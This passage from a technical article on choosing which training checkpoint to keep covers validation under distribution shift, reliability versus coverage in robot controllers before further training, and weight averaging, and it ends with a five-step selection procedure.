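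Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with a test every 100. For one choice of checkpoint they used accuracy on held-out people from the training sources, and for the other an oracle that saw accuracy on the target. The table shows the gain over plain ERM for the ten best combinations of pretraining, architecture and training objective:

| Shift | Gain with source validation | Gain with oracle | Share recovered |
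|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | 2.31 points | 4.31 points | about 53% |
| Cross-position | 2.00 points | 7.61 points | about 26% |

The percentages are shares of the improvement over a simpler training method. Napoli and Borin did not report a comparison between source validation and keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing the wrong checkpoint lowered the gain by 2.0 points for the first shift and 5.6 for the second.

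Even these differences overstate how much a better rule could improve results. The oracle relies on target labels that a user would not have, and it can select a different checkpoint for every run and target. Its result is also the highest of about 100 scores, so it includes the kind of luck that Chang and colleagues measured. Choosing the checkpoint on half of the target data and scoring it on the other half would remove this luck.

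Luck probably does not explain all of it. If scores stayed level throughout training apart from noise, the oracle's choices would average about step 5,000. For one of the four networks, they averaged about step 3,500, compared with 4,700 under source validation, and the choices for the other three also shifted earlier. Target accuracy therefore seems to peak before source accuracy, as expected if late training strengthens features that work only on the sources.

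### A checkpoint to train further

A user who plans more training needs another kind of test. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) studies robot controllers that first learn to imitate human demonstrations and then improve through further training. It measures reliability (the success rate on a single attempt) and coverage (the share of starting positions from which the robot succeeds at least once in many attempts).

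Suppose there are two starting positions. An early checkpoint succeeds half the time from each, and a late one always succeeds from the first but only 10% of the time from the second. The late checkpoint is more reliable on a single attempt, with an average success rate of 55% against 50%. In ten attempts, however, the early one's average chance of succeeding at least once is 99.9%, compared with 83% for the late one, whose chance from the second position is only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

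Real training runs showed this pattern, with coverage peaking earlier than reliability and then declining. Similarly, Zhou and Li's model became able to solve fewer Countdown puzzles while its success rate per answer rose. On two simulated tasks, Sun and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the last checkpoint and from an earlier one with similar reliability but more coverage. The earlier checkpoint led to a higher success rate for the same amount of practice. It also worked better as a starting point for supervised fine-tuning on a separate set of tasks, so the advantage does not depend on the robot generating its own training data.

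Measuring coverage on a real robot would take too many attempts, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from recorded demonstrations. For each recorded situation, the controller proposes many actions, and the researchers measure how far each one is from what the human did. They use the errors of the closest proposals to estimate coverage and the errors of more distant ones to estimate reliability. They then rescale both scores over the training run and choose the checkpoint whose weaker score is best. On one simulated task, this led to epoch 350, and a similar balance of scores from actual attempts led to the same checkpoint.

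On a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, the method chose epoch 46 of 200. That checkpoint beat the last one by 10 percentage points on single attempts and by 20 points on success within five attempts. The test used only 20 starting positions, so the 20-point gap is four positions. Coverage alone is also not enough to choose a checkpoint. Among much earlier and less reliable checkpoints, the best one for starting reinforcement learning varied with the task and with how much reinforcement learning followed.

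### Averaging weights

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints avoids having to choose one. The resulting network takes no more compute to run than a single checkpoint, unlike Stern and Weinshall's output ensembles. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), Pavel Izmailov and others proposed averaging weights from a single training run. In *Model Soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and others extended the idea to separately fine-tuned copies of one model.

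The benefit of averaging checkpoints depends on how they differ. For example, if the loss is ½sx², where x is the signed distance from the minimum, checkpoints at x = 2 and x = −1 have losses of 2s and 0.5s, while their average, at x = 0.5, has a loss of only 0.125s. If the checkpoints are instead on the same side, at x = 2 and x = 1, their average is at x = 1.5 and has a higher loss than the better checkpoint. Averaging therefore removes oscillation but can undo progress. If a weight that carries a feature falls from 1 to 0 between two checkpoints, averaging them restores it to 0.5, so the feature is weakened instead of absent.

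Ruan, Chen and colleagues averaged the weights from epochs 3 and 10 of a LoRA run. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, epoch 3 scored 75.6%, epoch 10 scored 76.4%, and the averaged model scored 78.5%. On six shifted tests, the averaged model beat epoch 3 by 1.2 points and epoch 10 by 3.3. Averaging therefore worked better than choosing either checkpoint, although the result comes from only one pair.

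Other evidence on weight averaging is weaker. Averaging five neighbouring OLMo3 checkpoints reduced the swings in Wen and colleagues' tests but did not remove them. Napoli and Borin tested ERM++, which combines weight averaging with other changes to training, so their results do not isolate the effect of averaging. Used on its own, ERM++ improved cross-dataset accuracy by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

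### A practical procedure

These results support a procedure that treats the last checkpoint as the one to beat:

1. **Set aside two test sets before training.** Use one to choose and the other to confirm. Both should include the hardest conditions the model will face, such as known minority groups or data from a second source.
2. **Save five to ten checkpoints across the run, as well as the last.** Include one from just before the learning rate starts to fall and two or three close together near the end, because a single checkpoint can be worse than both its neighbours. Comparing many more mainly adds luck.
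3. **Test what the model is for.** If it will write answers, score written answers instead of validation loss. If it will train further, run a short trial of that training from each candidate, as Wen and colleagues did with OLMo3. If someone will reuse its features, fit a new readout with as many labels as that person will have.
4. **Try repairs on the last checkpoint.** Refit its readout on balanced data if possible, and test an average of its weights with those of an earlier checkpoint.
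5. **Confirm the winner against the last checkpoint on the second test set.** Count only the questions on which they differ.

For the fifth step, suppose that out of 1,000 questions, an earlier checkpoint gets 40 right that the last one gets wrong, and the last one gets 20 right that the earlier one gets wrong. The earlier checkpoint leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about √60/1,000, or 0.8 points. That is reasonable evidence for switching to it, but a lead of 7 questions to 5 would not be.

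The last checkpoint is a sound default after ordinary training if the learning rate has fallen close to zero, validation accuracy has not dropped, and the model will be used on data like its training data. It is also the sensible choice when only a few dozen validation examples are available. It is riskier if training gave extra weight to minority groups, if many labels are systematically wrong, or if the model will be used on data from a different source. It is also riskier after reinforcement learning when users will sample many answers per problem, and before any further stage of training.
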